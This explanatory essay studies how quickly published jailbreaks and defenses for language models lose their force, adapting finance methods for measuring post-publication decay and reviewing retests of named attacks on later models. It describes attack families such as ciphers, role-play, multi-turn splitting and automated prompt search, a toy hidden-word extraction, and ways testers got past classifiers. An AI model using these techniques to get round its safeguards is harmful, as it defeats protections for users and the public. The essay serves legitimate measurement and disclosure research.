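# How Quickly Published Jailbreaks and Published Defenses Lose Their Force

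## What it means for a jailbreak or a defense to lose its force

A jailbreak is an input, or a procedure for making inputs, that gets a language model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. A defense is any measure meant to stop jailbreaks, whether training, instructions, filters or a combination. Users of ChatGPT began trading jailbreaks on social media soon after its release in late 2022, and researchers have since produced separate literatures on attacks and defenses.

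Developers can block a jailbreak once it is published, and attackers can design around a published defense. How fast each happens matters to anyone deciding whether to publish, because publishing a jailbreak that stops working within weeks does less harm than publishing one that works for years. But "stops working" can refer to several different events, and a figure for speed means little unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

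### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. At that stage it will continue a recipe for poison about as readily as a recipe for soup. Developers then add layers of safeguards so that it refuses harmful requests.

In safety training, developers change the model itself by showing it examples of good answers and adjusting it towards the outputs that human raters prefer. They also construct attacks and train the model to handle them, which is called adversarial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, since developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Publication matters here largely because a published jailbreak is such an example.

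System instructions are text that the developer, or a company using the model, places before every conversation. They specify the model's role and what it should not reveal. They take almost no effort to change, and the model does not always follow them.

A safety classifier is a separate model that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the classifiers built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An earlier version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer alone. Its successor checks the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. To save money, a later design runs a cheap classifier on all traffic and sends only about a tenth of it to a stronger one.

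### The main families of attack

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts the jailbreak techniques found in 1,364 conversations, which came from 48 master's students in Rome who each spent two hours attacking an Italian-language model. Several of its families of techniques require only typed text. Role-play casts the model as a character, or sets the request inside a story, so that the usual rules seem not to apply. Encoding disguises the request with a cipher, odd spelling or fragments. Persuasion uses tactics that people use on each other, such as claims of authority or urgency. An attacker can spread any of these over many messages, so that each looks innocent and the purpose emerges only late in the conversation.

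Other attacks are generated by software. To produce optimized strings, a program with access to a model's internals searches for text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. In automated search, a second language model repeatedly writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) describes both approaches. Older techniques such as ciphers are still used. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 relied on ciphers.

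Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. An attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow them instead of the user's instructions.

### Prompt, technique and weakness

In one harmless task from the Rome exercise, the system instructions forbid the model to reveal a hidden word, such as "marigold".

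An attacker asks for the word in a simple letter-substitution code, and the model decodes the question and answers it. The developer blocks that exact message, so the prompt no longer works. But the technique still produces working prompts, and the attacker gets the word again by writing a new question in the same code. The developer then trains the model to refuse any question about the word in that code, which stops the technique from working. The attacker makes up a different code, and the model answers "marigold" again. The developer has not removed the weakness, which is the property of the model that the technique used: the model can read many more kinds of writing than its safety training covered.

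At each stage the developer could truthfully announce a patch (a change to a deployed model or its filters that stops a known jailbreak), but the patch did not affect the next level down.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this weakness mismatched generalization and pairs it with another, competing objectives: developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the two against each other. OpenAI and Anthropic had already updated their models against known jailbreaks when the paper's tests were run on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. New attacks built on the two weaknesses still succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tried, including every one in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing. Those models are long obsolete, but this remains one of the clearest cases of patches that stopped known jailbreaks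 but not new ones exploiting the same weaknesses.

Later authors draw the same distinctions in other words. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate prompt from technique by defining an attack instance as a transformation of one harmful prompt into another, and a jailbreaking method as a process that constructs a set of such transformations. Javier Rando, in his essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), separates technique from weakness by distinguishing a better attack on an old vulnerability from the discovery of a new one, and finds the better attack "not very interesting academically".

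Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a modern patch. Amazon researchers had found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model released on June 9, 2026. By June 30 Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Three weeks is quick, but the company had withdrawn the model from everyone for most of that time, and the new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and in the same announcement Anthropic called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

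A redesign that targets a weakness shared by several techniques may still only reduce the rate of successful attacks. Testers got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by scattering a request in pieces or by having the model disguise its answer. To address both, the new design checks the prompt and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 test queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate fell by roughly half, but the new figure rests on only two vulnerabilities. Patching techniques one by one may not be enough either. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

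An attack's breadth is separate from its level. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unlocks a single behavior. A developer may reasonably postpone fixing a narrow one.

### Why attacks stop working

When a jailbreak stops working, most people think of a targeted patch, which requires the developer to know of the attack. The developer may learn of it from publication or through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo. Even an attack kept secret may not last long, because a second party may independently find the same flaw and report it, which is called rediscovery.

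General hardening of a model weakens published attacks as a by-product. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads attacks on frontier models at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared two models released six months apart. Breaking the older one took about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while breaking the newer one took his team more than seven hours. Davies credits targeted investment by the companies more than any growth in the models' intelligence, and his team still broke every model it tested. The hardening was also uneven. One model took about five hours to break with requests for help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes with other harmful requests, so an attack can stop working for one purpose and still work for another.

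Sometimes a jailbreak stops working even though nobody fixed the flaw it exploited. The developer may have replaced the model with one trained differently, on which the attack happens to fail, or retired the model, leaving the attack no target. It would be a mistake to count a retirement as a success for the defense.

All these causes can act at once, which makes it hard to explain why an attack succeeds less often after publication (the post-publication decline). Some of the decline would have happened without publication, a problem finance researchers have also faced with published patterns in stock returns. Testing on a snapshot, a dated and fixed version of a model, removes part of the uncertainty. Without that option, Wei and colleagues collected the data for each model within a six-day window to limit the effect of small updates.

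### Hosted models and downloaded copies

Most of these causes depend on the developer controlling the model. When a model is hosted on the developer's own servers or a partner's, a change reaches every user at once, but that change can also loosen the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company adjusted its filters so that about 85% fewer biology queries fell back to a weaker model. Anthropic wanted to reduce false alarms, and nothing in the announcement suggests that old attacks began working again. Still, an attack that has weakened against a hosted model could become effective again after such a change.

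An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or "weights", anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version but cannot patch copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on one of those copies will keep working on it. Hosting sites can remove the model's files, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined users can find copies elsewhere.

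Whether a jailbreak keeps working may matter less for open-weight models, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the safeguards away and doesn't need a clever prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the safeguards of open-weight models "relatively easy to remove", and according to the summary of Davies's talk, these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. It is more troubling that attackers can study a frozen copy of a model for flaws that similar hosted models share. Researchers can also use a frozen copy as a control, since a fall in an attack's measured success on a model that cannot change means that the test has changed.

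### Measuring the loss

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, for which an attack obtains the forbidden output according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and this choice can affect the rate more than any other factor. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

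The number of attempts matters nearly as much. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, even if the attack doesn't improve. Nguyen and colleagues also gave each request to Llama 2, an old open-weight model, 100 times without a jailbreak. The stricter judge found at least one success for half the requests.

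A fall in a jailbreak's success rate from one year to the next is evidence that it has weakened only if the requests, the judge, the number of attempts and the model's settings stayed the same. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the usual practice, in which such conditions vary, to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

A jailbreak's force also depends on how capable it leaves the model, which the success rate doesn't measure. A jailbreak can get past the safeguards but leave the model too muddled to be useful. Zhu and colleagues found that under their 28 jailbreaks, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. This suggests that an old attack may give attackers more useful answers as models improve,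 provided it still gets past the safeguards.

To turn a decline into a speed, one can borrow the half-life from physics: the time in which an attack's success rate, or its chance of still working, falls by half. If the decline is exponential, and the rate falls from S₀ to S₁ over a time t, then

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(S₀ / S₁)

A hypothetical attack succeeds on 60% of requests at publication and 20% a year later. Its success rate has fallen by a factor of three, so its half-life is 12 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 7.6 months.

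If an attack's success rate falls from 60% to 20% over 12 months, its half-life is about 7.6 months, provided the rate fell by the same proportion each month. Had it fallen in a straight line, it would have reached 30% after nine months. Had a single patch caused the whole drop, the rate would have stayed at 60% until the patch, and no half-life would describe the decline well. Two measurements are not enough to distinguish these histories. The half-life also depends on the level toward which the rate is falling, because some models comply with some harmful requests when asked plainly. If 10% of the requests in this example would succeed without any attack, the attack's own contribution fell from 50 percentage points to 10, and its half-life is about 5.2 months.

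For a collection of attacks, one can instead measure how long each lasted. If an attack still works at the last test, only its minimum lifetime is known, and statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with the same problem in a different setting. It recorded the step at which an AI agent first took a certain action, and treated any run without that action by step 20 as censored there. It then used Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of cases still surviving at each point and count a censored case as a survivor for as long as it was under observation.

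Estimates of how long jailbreaks or defenses last can be badly misleading if they leave out the ones that still work. Suppose researchers follow ten jailbreaks for a year, and four stop working, after two, four, six and eight months. Those four lasted five months on average. But the other six still work at the end of the year, so the median lifetime of all ten is more than a year, and nobody yet knows how much more.

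The lifespan of a defense has to be measured differently from that of an attack. One developer can stop an attack on its own hosted models, whereas a defense fails when any one attacker succeeds, and if that attacker publishes the method, everyone else has it too. As with repeated attempts, small chances add up across attackers. If 90 independent attackers each have a 1% chance of breaking a defense in a given month, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them will. How long a defense lasts in calendar time therefore depends heavily on how many people are trying to break it and how hard they try.

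Whether a defense holds also depends on what its attackers know. A static test runs a defense against a fixed set of attacks made without knowledge of it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense and is usually the harder test. The people recruited for a test are also rarely the best attackers a defense will meet. In the paid trials of Anthropic's two-stage classifier, no participant found one jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

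## How finance measures what publication does to a finding

Finance researchers split the decline of published stock-return patterns into parts to separate the effect of publication from other causes. They still disagree about how much of the decline publication causes, and most of their objections to one another also apply to jailbreaks.

### What a stock-return predictor is

A stock-return predictor is information about companies available today that helps forecast which shares will do better than others next month. One example is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen a lot to keep outperforming shares that have fallen.

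Researchers measure a predictor by calculating what someone would have earned by trading on it. Each month they rank all shares by, say, momentum. They then imagine a trader who buys the top fifth and sells the bottom fifth short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the top fifth gains 1.5% that month and the bottom fifth gains 0.9%, the portfolio earns 0.6%. Market-wide rises and falls largely cancel out.

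A portfolio like this may have made money in the past through luck, since researchers have tried many characteristics and some will have worked by chance in any given period. The profit may instead have been a payment for bearing risk, in which case investors who read about it have no reason to change what they hold. Or investors may have been mispricing the shares. Traders who learn of such a mistake can profit by betting against it, which is called arbitrage, and their trades push prices back towards their correct level.

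Years usually pass between the last month of data in a study and the month a journal publishes it, and this gap helps to tell apart the possible explanations for the returns the study found. Returns due to luck should disappear as soon as the data end, whether or not anyone publishes. Returns from mispricing should last until traders learn of it, and returns that compensate investors for risk should continue after publication.

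### Three windows and two dummy variables

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors from 80 studies and split the history of each into three windows. The original sample averaged 323 months. The window between the end of that sample and publication averaged 56 months, and the window after publication averaged 156, with the data ending in 2013. They then estimated this regression:

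R_it = α_i + β₁ S_it + β₂ P_it + e_it

R_it is the return on predictor i in month t, and α_i is a separate constant for each predictor, so the regression compares each predictor with its own past. The dummy variable S is 1 in months after the original sample but before publication, P is 1 in months after publication, and both are otherwise 0. β₁ and β₂ measure how far returns in those two periods fell below returns in the original sample, and e_it is the unexplained remainder.

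The average predictor earned 0.582% a month in its original sample. McLean and Pontiff estimated that its monthly return was 0.150 percentage points lower out of sample (β₁) and 0.337 points lower after publication (β₂), declines of 26% and 58%. They attribute the 32-percentage-point difference to traders who had learned of the predictor from the publication.

They treat the 26% as an upper bound on the effect of luck and selective reporting (often called data mining), because some traders probably hear of a result before a journal prints it. On average, the papers appeared in an online repository of working papers about a year before journal publication. Trading volume in the affected shares was already about 9% higher in the middle window. If early readers caused part of the 26%, then luck and selective reporting caused less than 26 points and informed trading more than 32.

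These figures are imprecise. The standard error of β₁ is 0.077, so a 95% interval for the out-of-sample decline runs from about zero to about half of the original return. The 32 points attributed to publication also depend on the method. Simple averages across the predictors give declines of 31% and 55%, which leaves 24 points for publication. When McLean and Pontiff removed anything affecting all predictors in the same month, the declines were 31% and 53%, a difference of between 22 and 23 points. The gap between the two coefficients in the main regression is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024).

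Returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns. After publication, the monthly return of a predictor that began one standard deviation above the average fell by about 0.22 percentage points more than the average predictor's. The highest original returns may have owed the most to luck, or traders may have pursued the largest profits first. Nearly all of this extra decline had already occurred before publication, so the journals' readers caused little of it.

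Trading costs give only weak evidence that traders correct prices after a finding is published. Predictors that relied on volatile or thinly traded shares, which are expensive to trade, had higher returns after publication, as one would expect if traders corrected prices wherever they could do so cheaply. But most of these predictors had also earned more before publication, and on five of the six cost measures, the decline in returns did not differ significantly between predictors with high and low trading costs.

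Traders' behavior provides better evidence. Before publication, short sellers bet slightly more against the shares that a predictor marked as overpriced than against those it marked as underpriced, and after publication this gap roughly tripled. Predictors that had risen and fallen with other unpublished ones also began to move with published ones after publication, as we would expect if the same funds were trading on all the published predictors.

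The decline took years. Returns in the first year after the original sample were about the same as before, which is odd if luck explained much of the original returns. They were then more than 0.2 percentage points a month below the original level until two years after publication, and more than 0.4 points below it in the third and fourth years. McLean and Pontiff warn against reading too much into single years and know of no theory that specifies how long the decline should take.

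The headline numbers also changed considerably before the final version. The January and May 2013 drafts had 82 predictors, of which the authors could reproduce 72, and reported declines of 10% and 35%. The 10% decline was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An undated draft with 95 predictors reported 25% and 56%. The share attributed to publication rose from 25 points to 31 and then to 32 in the final version, while the bound on luck more than doubled. Leaving out predictors that failed to reproduce does not seem to explain the lower early figures, since dropping the 12 weakest from the final sample gives declines of 28% and 59%. Estimates from using this method on a few dozen jailbreaks should move at least as much.

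### Why returns did not fall abroad

*Anomalies Across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States, although traders elsewhere can read the same journals. The American results resembled McLean and Pontiff's, with returns 38% lower after the original sample period and 62% lower after publication. Across the other 38 markets, the change after publication ranged from a 19% fall to a 42% rise, depending on how the markets were combined.

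This is a problem for the claim that publication alone causes the decline, and a bigger problem for the claim that the predictors were luck. Most of the original researchers had searched only American data, yet in later years the predictors earned about two thirds as much abroad as they originally earned in the US. Lu, Stambaugh and Yuan (2017), in *Anomalies Abroad*, also found that nine prominent American predictors worked in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the UK.

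Jacobs and Müller conclude that traders correct prices in the US but face barriers elsewhere. On this view, even the decline before publication came mainly from trading, and luck explains much less than 26%. They tested this using only predictors that had been similarly profitable in the US and abroad. Among larger companies, whose shares are easier to trade, returns on these predictors fell by 25% to 38% abroad and by 76% to 82% in the US. Easier trading may therefore explain part of the gap, but most of the foreign declines in these tests were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They infer the barriers from the part of the gap that remains.

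Jacobs and Müller also describe a result that counts against their view. Linnainmaa and Roberts studied 36 accounting predictors and found that market-adjusted returns were about 60% lower both before and after the original sample period. Investors could not have traded on the papers before they existed, so the lower earlier returns suggest that luck raised the returns in the original samples.

### Predictors that nobody published

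A harder test of the publication effect is to follow findings that were never published. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) generated some 29,000 ratios from about 240 items in company accounts, with no theory about which ratios should matter. For each of roughly 200 published predictors, they kept the ratios that passed a common threshold for statistical significance over the years the original study covered. This left about 6,000 unpublished comparisons for each published predictor.

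After the original samples ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their return and the unpublished ones kept 51%. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether peer review selects more durable predictors than a crude search, and they accept that investors seem to learn about mispricing from journals. But their result raises doubt about McLean and Pontiff's claim, because if unpublished predictors weakened about as much, publication may have had little to do with the decline.

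One alternative cause is that information technology made it easier for everyone to find and exploit patterns in prices, published or not. When Chen and colleagues add a dummy variable for the years after 2004, it accounts for a fall of about 60% of the original return, and the remaining decline after the original sample is roughly zero. The standard error is about 15 points, and the estimate covers predictors that their discoverers did not explain as compensation for risk, which are more than four fifths of the total. The strongest ratios from 1963 to 1980 also kept their full return, on average, until 2004, then fell to about 40% of it. If their earlier returns had been due to luck, the fall would have come in 1981.

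Defenders can reply that publication affected the unpublished ratios too. All 20 of the strongest groups of ratios from 1963 to 1980 belonged to themes that journals also covered, such as investment or the issuing of shares, and much of that coverage came between the mid-1990s and 2008. A trader who reads about one measure of investment may well trade on similar measures. Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. When they dropped ratios whose returns had a correlation above 0.10 with the published predictor they were compared with, the result barely changed. They also set aside ratios with a correlation above 0.50 with any predictor from an earlier or contemporary study. Of the rest, those with strong original results still performed much like published predictors. But this second check keeps ratios with correlations just below 0.50, which is a substantial overlap, and it leaves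 out predictors discovered later.

McLean and Pontiff's own control for time is another possible reply. They remove the average return across predictors in each month, which in effect compares published predictors with ones still awaiting publication, and a 53% decline remains. This control group produces a more favorable result than ratios that nobody would ever publish.

The most recent defense, Ivković and Zekhnini's *Publication Effect* (2026), examines how quickly share prices reacted when companies released the figures behind 34 accounting predictors. Before a predictor was published, prices moved modestly and then drifted. After it was published, most of the adjustment came within a few days. *Publication Effect* argues that a predictor that was only a product of data mining would produce almost no reaction on those days. The effect varied widely, and some reactions reversed. It was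 strongest for predictors that also forecast company earnings well, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. This is good evidence that the predictors contain real information. It is weaker evidence that publication caused the change, because the main comparison is between shares ranked high and low on published predictors, and automated trading may have sped up reactions to unpublished ones as well.

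Traders probably did learn from the journals, but the 32-point drop in returns that McLean and Pontiff attribute to publication may be too large, even though they present it as a minimum. Anything that weakened all predictors after 2004 falls mostly in the post-publication period, and subtracting the decline between the end of the original sample and publication does not remove it.

### The same three windows for jailbreaks

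For a jailbreak, the original sample becomes the models that the paper tested. The middle window becomes other models available on the same date, which the authors did not use to develop the attack. The last window contains later versions of the models, released after publication. With attack success rate as the outcome, the regression is

A_jm = α_j + β₁ O_jm + β₂ L_jm + e_jm

Here A_jm is the success rate of attack j on model m, and α_j is the attack's average rate on the paper's own models. O is 1 for other models of the same date, and L is 1 for later versions.

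Published success rates can be flattering for much the same reason as published returns. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that an attack can have many variants and that the published figure may come from the best one. It proposes reporting the shortfall

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate

If the best variant succeeds on 80% of requests and the variants average 60%, the shortfall is 0.25. Someone who picked a variant at random could expect a success rate a quarter lower than the advertised 80%.

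Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of requests on the paper's models, 60% on other models of the same date and 20% on later versions. Then β₁ is −20 percentage points and β₂ is −60. McLean and Pontiff would divide both by the original 80%, giving a selection effect of 25% and a total fall of 75%. What followed publication can therefore account for at most the difference, which is 50% of the original success rate.

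The 50 points are the most that publication could account for, because developers also make their models harder to break for reasons unrelated to the paper. This limit holds only if no developer knew of the attack when the researchers tested the other models. If some had already patched it, part of the 25% is due to disclosure.

Another difficulty with the middle window is that an attack may do worse on another company's model simply because that model is different, even if the original result involved no luck. Researchers can check by rerunning the attack on the original snapshot with new requests and a variant chosen in advance. If the success rate drops to 60% there too, the original figure was inflated. If it stays at 80%, the attack transfers badly, and researchers should not subtract the 25% drop when measuring the attack's decline on later versions of the original model.

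### A control group and a placebo

To separate publication from general hardening, researchers would need attacks that stayed secret. These should match the published ones in technique, age and original success rate, and the developer should not know about them either. Suppose such a group has these results:

| | Models in the paper | Other models, same date | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published attack | 80% | 60% | 20% |
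| Matched undisclosed attacks | 80% | 60% | 45% |

The undisclosed attacks fell from 60% to 45% with no publication to blame. General hardening therefore took 15 percentage points, or 18.75 points when measured against the original 80%. The published attack fell by a further 25 percentage points, which leaves 31.25 points for publication. In the regression, researchers would add a term for the combination of "later version" and "published attack":

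A_jm = α_j + β₁ O_jm + β₂ L_jm + δ (L_jm × D_j) + e_jm

D is 1 if the attack was published. In this example, β₂ becomes −35 percentage points, the total fall for attacks that stayed secret, and δ is −25 percentage points, the extra fall for published attacks.

Using a control group is safer than assuming that models become steadily harder to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Claude models on the two families of attack used against all three. The newest, Fable 5.1, was the least robust, with an attack success rate of 8.19%, against 2.72% for Fable 5 and 5.76% for Opus 4.8. Assuming a linear trend would misestimate the change in robustness in a case like this.

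Researchers could build the control group much as Chen and colleagues built theirs. They could run an automated search for attacks, keep those that match published ones on the original models, and store them unpublished. Keeping attacks secret would be harder than keeping stock predictors secret. Each test on a hosted model sends the attack to the developer, who may notice it, so the researchers should test sparingly. Someone else may also rediscover the attack. A patch for a published attack may stop a similar unpublished one, which would make publication's effect look too small. Chen and colleagues faced the same overlap problem.

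Models whose developers do nothing about a published attack could provide another comparison, similar to Jacobs and Müller's foreign markets. If the attack weakens only on models whose developers responded to it, that would suggest that publication weakens attacks by prompting patches.

Publication cannot change a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so researchers can use one for a placebo test. They should run both the published and the undisclosed attacks on the same copy at the start and end of the study, with the same requests and settings. If the published attacks seem to weaken more than the undisclosed ones, the method is producing a false publication effect. The cause might be a new judge that is stricter about the kind of answer the published attacks produce. The control group cannot correct for that, because it only removes errors that affect both groups equally.

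A search of research preprints found no study that had applied the three-window design to jailbreaks, but it did find repeat tests that could supply some of the data. *JailMeter* (2026), for instance, ran 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models of different ages and found lower success rates on the newer ones. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested attacks every two weeks, and *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. Without a control group, such tests cannot separate the effect of publication from that of general hardening.

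### Where the analogy fails

In arbitrage, traders gradually add money to a strategy until the remaining profit no longer covers their costs, so a predictor naturally keeps part of its return. Patching, by contrast, happens in steps. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), prompts shared in large online communities worked about equally well on two successive snapshots of GPT-3.5 and then lost effectiveness on the next one tested. Averages hide such steps, because an average decline of 50% could mean either that every attack works half as well or that half the attacks no longer work at all. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to publish, so a study should report results for individual attacks along with the average.

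Developers also choose what to patch. A trader cares about profit, while a developer has to consider how dangerous an attack is and how many harmless requests a fix would block. An average over published attacks may therefore be a poor estimate for one that developers consider minor. Publicity may influence the choice too, in which case a famous paper and an obscure one will have different effects even if they describe equally good attacks.

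Under coordinated disclosure, the developer may patch an attack before the paper describing it is published. A study that measures from publication could then find no decline, even though disclosure had already stopped the attack. McLean and Pontiff had a milder version of this problem, and they got the same findings when they used the date a paper first appeared online. Studies of jailbreaks should measure from the date the developer first learns of the attack, if that date is known. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) counts a jailbreak as known from the day it first appeared on a forum, which works for public posts but not for private reports.

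Finally, a stock return is an amount of money, and two researchers with the same prices and the same portfolio will calculate the same figure, but whether an attack counts as a success depends on the judge. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* counts an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges rate the result harmful. Researchers who save every answer can at least rescore old and new answers with the same judge.

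## Published jailbreaks retested on later models

Several groups have rerun published jailbreaks on later models, but nobody has yet tracked published jailbreaks alongside matched secret ones. Most success rates fell, some to zero, but the declines were uneven. Part of the apparent decline comes from how the researchers ran the tests.

### The February 2024 change to GPT-3.5

The oldest of these retests is in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later known as *JailbreakRadar*. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 17 attack methods and 160 forbidden questions. Every two weeks, they reran the methods that need no access to a model's internals on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On February 16, 2024, the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" switched from a June 2023 snapshot to a January 2024 one. The effectiveness of every attack except one then trended downward.

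The exception was PAIR, an automated search in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. The effectiveness of two other automated methods, TAP and GPTFuzz, also stayed fairly steady. Prompts written by hand largely stopped working, as did most that disguised the request with encodings or rare languages.

Success rates on GPT-4 barely moved, but "gpt-4" pointed to the same June 2023 snapshot throughout, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI neglected GPT-4 or that attacks last longer on stronger models. GPT-4 instead serves as a placebo test. Because the attacks, questions and judge were the same and the model hardly changed, its stable success rates make it likelier that the drop on GPT-3.5 came from the new snapshot. The timing also shows that the drop was a step rather than a gradual decay, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had trained the January snapshot on those prompts.

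The same study tested three generations of Meta's small open-weight Llama models. AIM, a famous role-play prompt, succeeded on 13% of questions with Llama 2 and on none with Llama 3 or 3.1. LAA, which combines a template with an automated search, succeeded on 88% with Llama 2 and Llama 3 and on 55% with Llama 3.1. Asking the questions without a jailbreak succeeded 39% of the time on Llama 3.1, partly because some of them concerned topics that models often discuss freely, such as political campaigning. All three handwritten jailbreaks scored 0% on that model, so adding one to a question made an answer less likely.

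### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

Retests are rare partly because someone first has to turn each paper into working code. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write this code, which took an average of 28 minutes per attack. The team rebuilt 30 attacks from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025. They first ran each attack on a model its paper had used, with the same requests and, where practical, the same judge. The rebuilt attacks had an average success rate of 84.3%, compared with 84.0% in the original papers.

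The published figures mostly hold up on the models used in the original papers. However, the agreement is slightly overstated, because when a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its paper's figure, the agents made another pass to find out why, and the team kept whichever version scored higher. One attack that scored 20 points above its paper's figure did not get the same scrutiny.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with one set of requests and one judge. Twenty of the attacks succeeded on at least half the requests on six or more of the models. This is limited evidence of durability, because eight of the ten models came out before the middle of 2025, so an attack could pass that test without working on either of the two newest. On those two, both from OpenAI, the average success rate was 29.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, compared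 with 74.5% for the older GPT-4o.

These averages allow a rough version of the three-window calculation borrowed from finance. The first window is the papers' own models, at 84.3%. The middle window needs a model of about the same date that the authors had not targeted. The closest is Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model from April 2025 that was not the target in any of the 30 reproduced experiments, and there the attacks averaged 71.4%. The last window is GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025, when 28 of the 30 attacks were already public. This gives

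β₁ = 71.4 − 84.3 = −12.9 percentage points

β₂ = 29.5 − 84.3 = −54.8 percentage points

Dividing both by the original success rate of 84.3% gives a selection effect of 15% and a total fall of 65%. Changes after publication therefore account for a loss of at most about 50% of the original rate. Using GPT-4o as the middle window raises that limit to 53%, but GPT-4o was the original target of 19 of the attacks, so it is hardly an independent test.

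That limit is approximate. Many of the papers used a different judge from the later tests, which adds noise to the first step. Qwen3-14B came out after about half of the papers, so it partly belongs in the last window. There is also no control group of unpublished attacks to show how much of the decline general hardening would have caused anyway. The most reliable figure is the fall from 74.5% on GPT-4o to 29.5% on GPT-5.1, because both tests used the same requests, judge and code.

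It would be a mistake to turn that fall into a half-life. When GPT-5.1 came out, some of the attacks were two years old and others were brand new. The average also describes very few of them:

| Attack and date of paper | Published rate | Rebuilt, same model | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, November 2023 | 41.6% | 42.0% | 0% |
| TAP, December 2023 | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| AIR, October 2024 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 78% |
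| Alphabet Index Mapping, June 2025 | 94.0% | 88.0% | 0% |
| JAIL-CON (one variant), October 2025 | 92.0% | 90.6% | 94% |

The AIR and JAIL-CON papers used a different set of requests from the GPT-5.1 test, so the comparisons in those two rows are less exact. Still, a jailbreak's age alone doesn't determine whether it works on a later model. Alphabet Index Mapping was five months old when GPT-5.1 came out and did not work on it at all, while AIR was a year old and still worked on most requests.

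The type of attack seems to matter more. On GPT-5.1, attacks that put the request into code or another structured format had an average success rate of 65.2%, compared with 26.0% for attacks that scrambled or encoded it. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers of commercial assistants have less room to refuse code and structured documents because their products must handle them reliably. If they are right, an attack lasts longest when blocking it would also block the most useful behavior. The results for GPT-OSS-120B fit this guess, since structured formats almost never worked on it (2.1%) and there was less need for it to satisfy paying customers, but one comparison between two models is weak evidence.

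### Falls that come from the test

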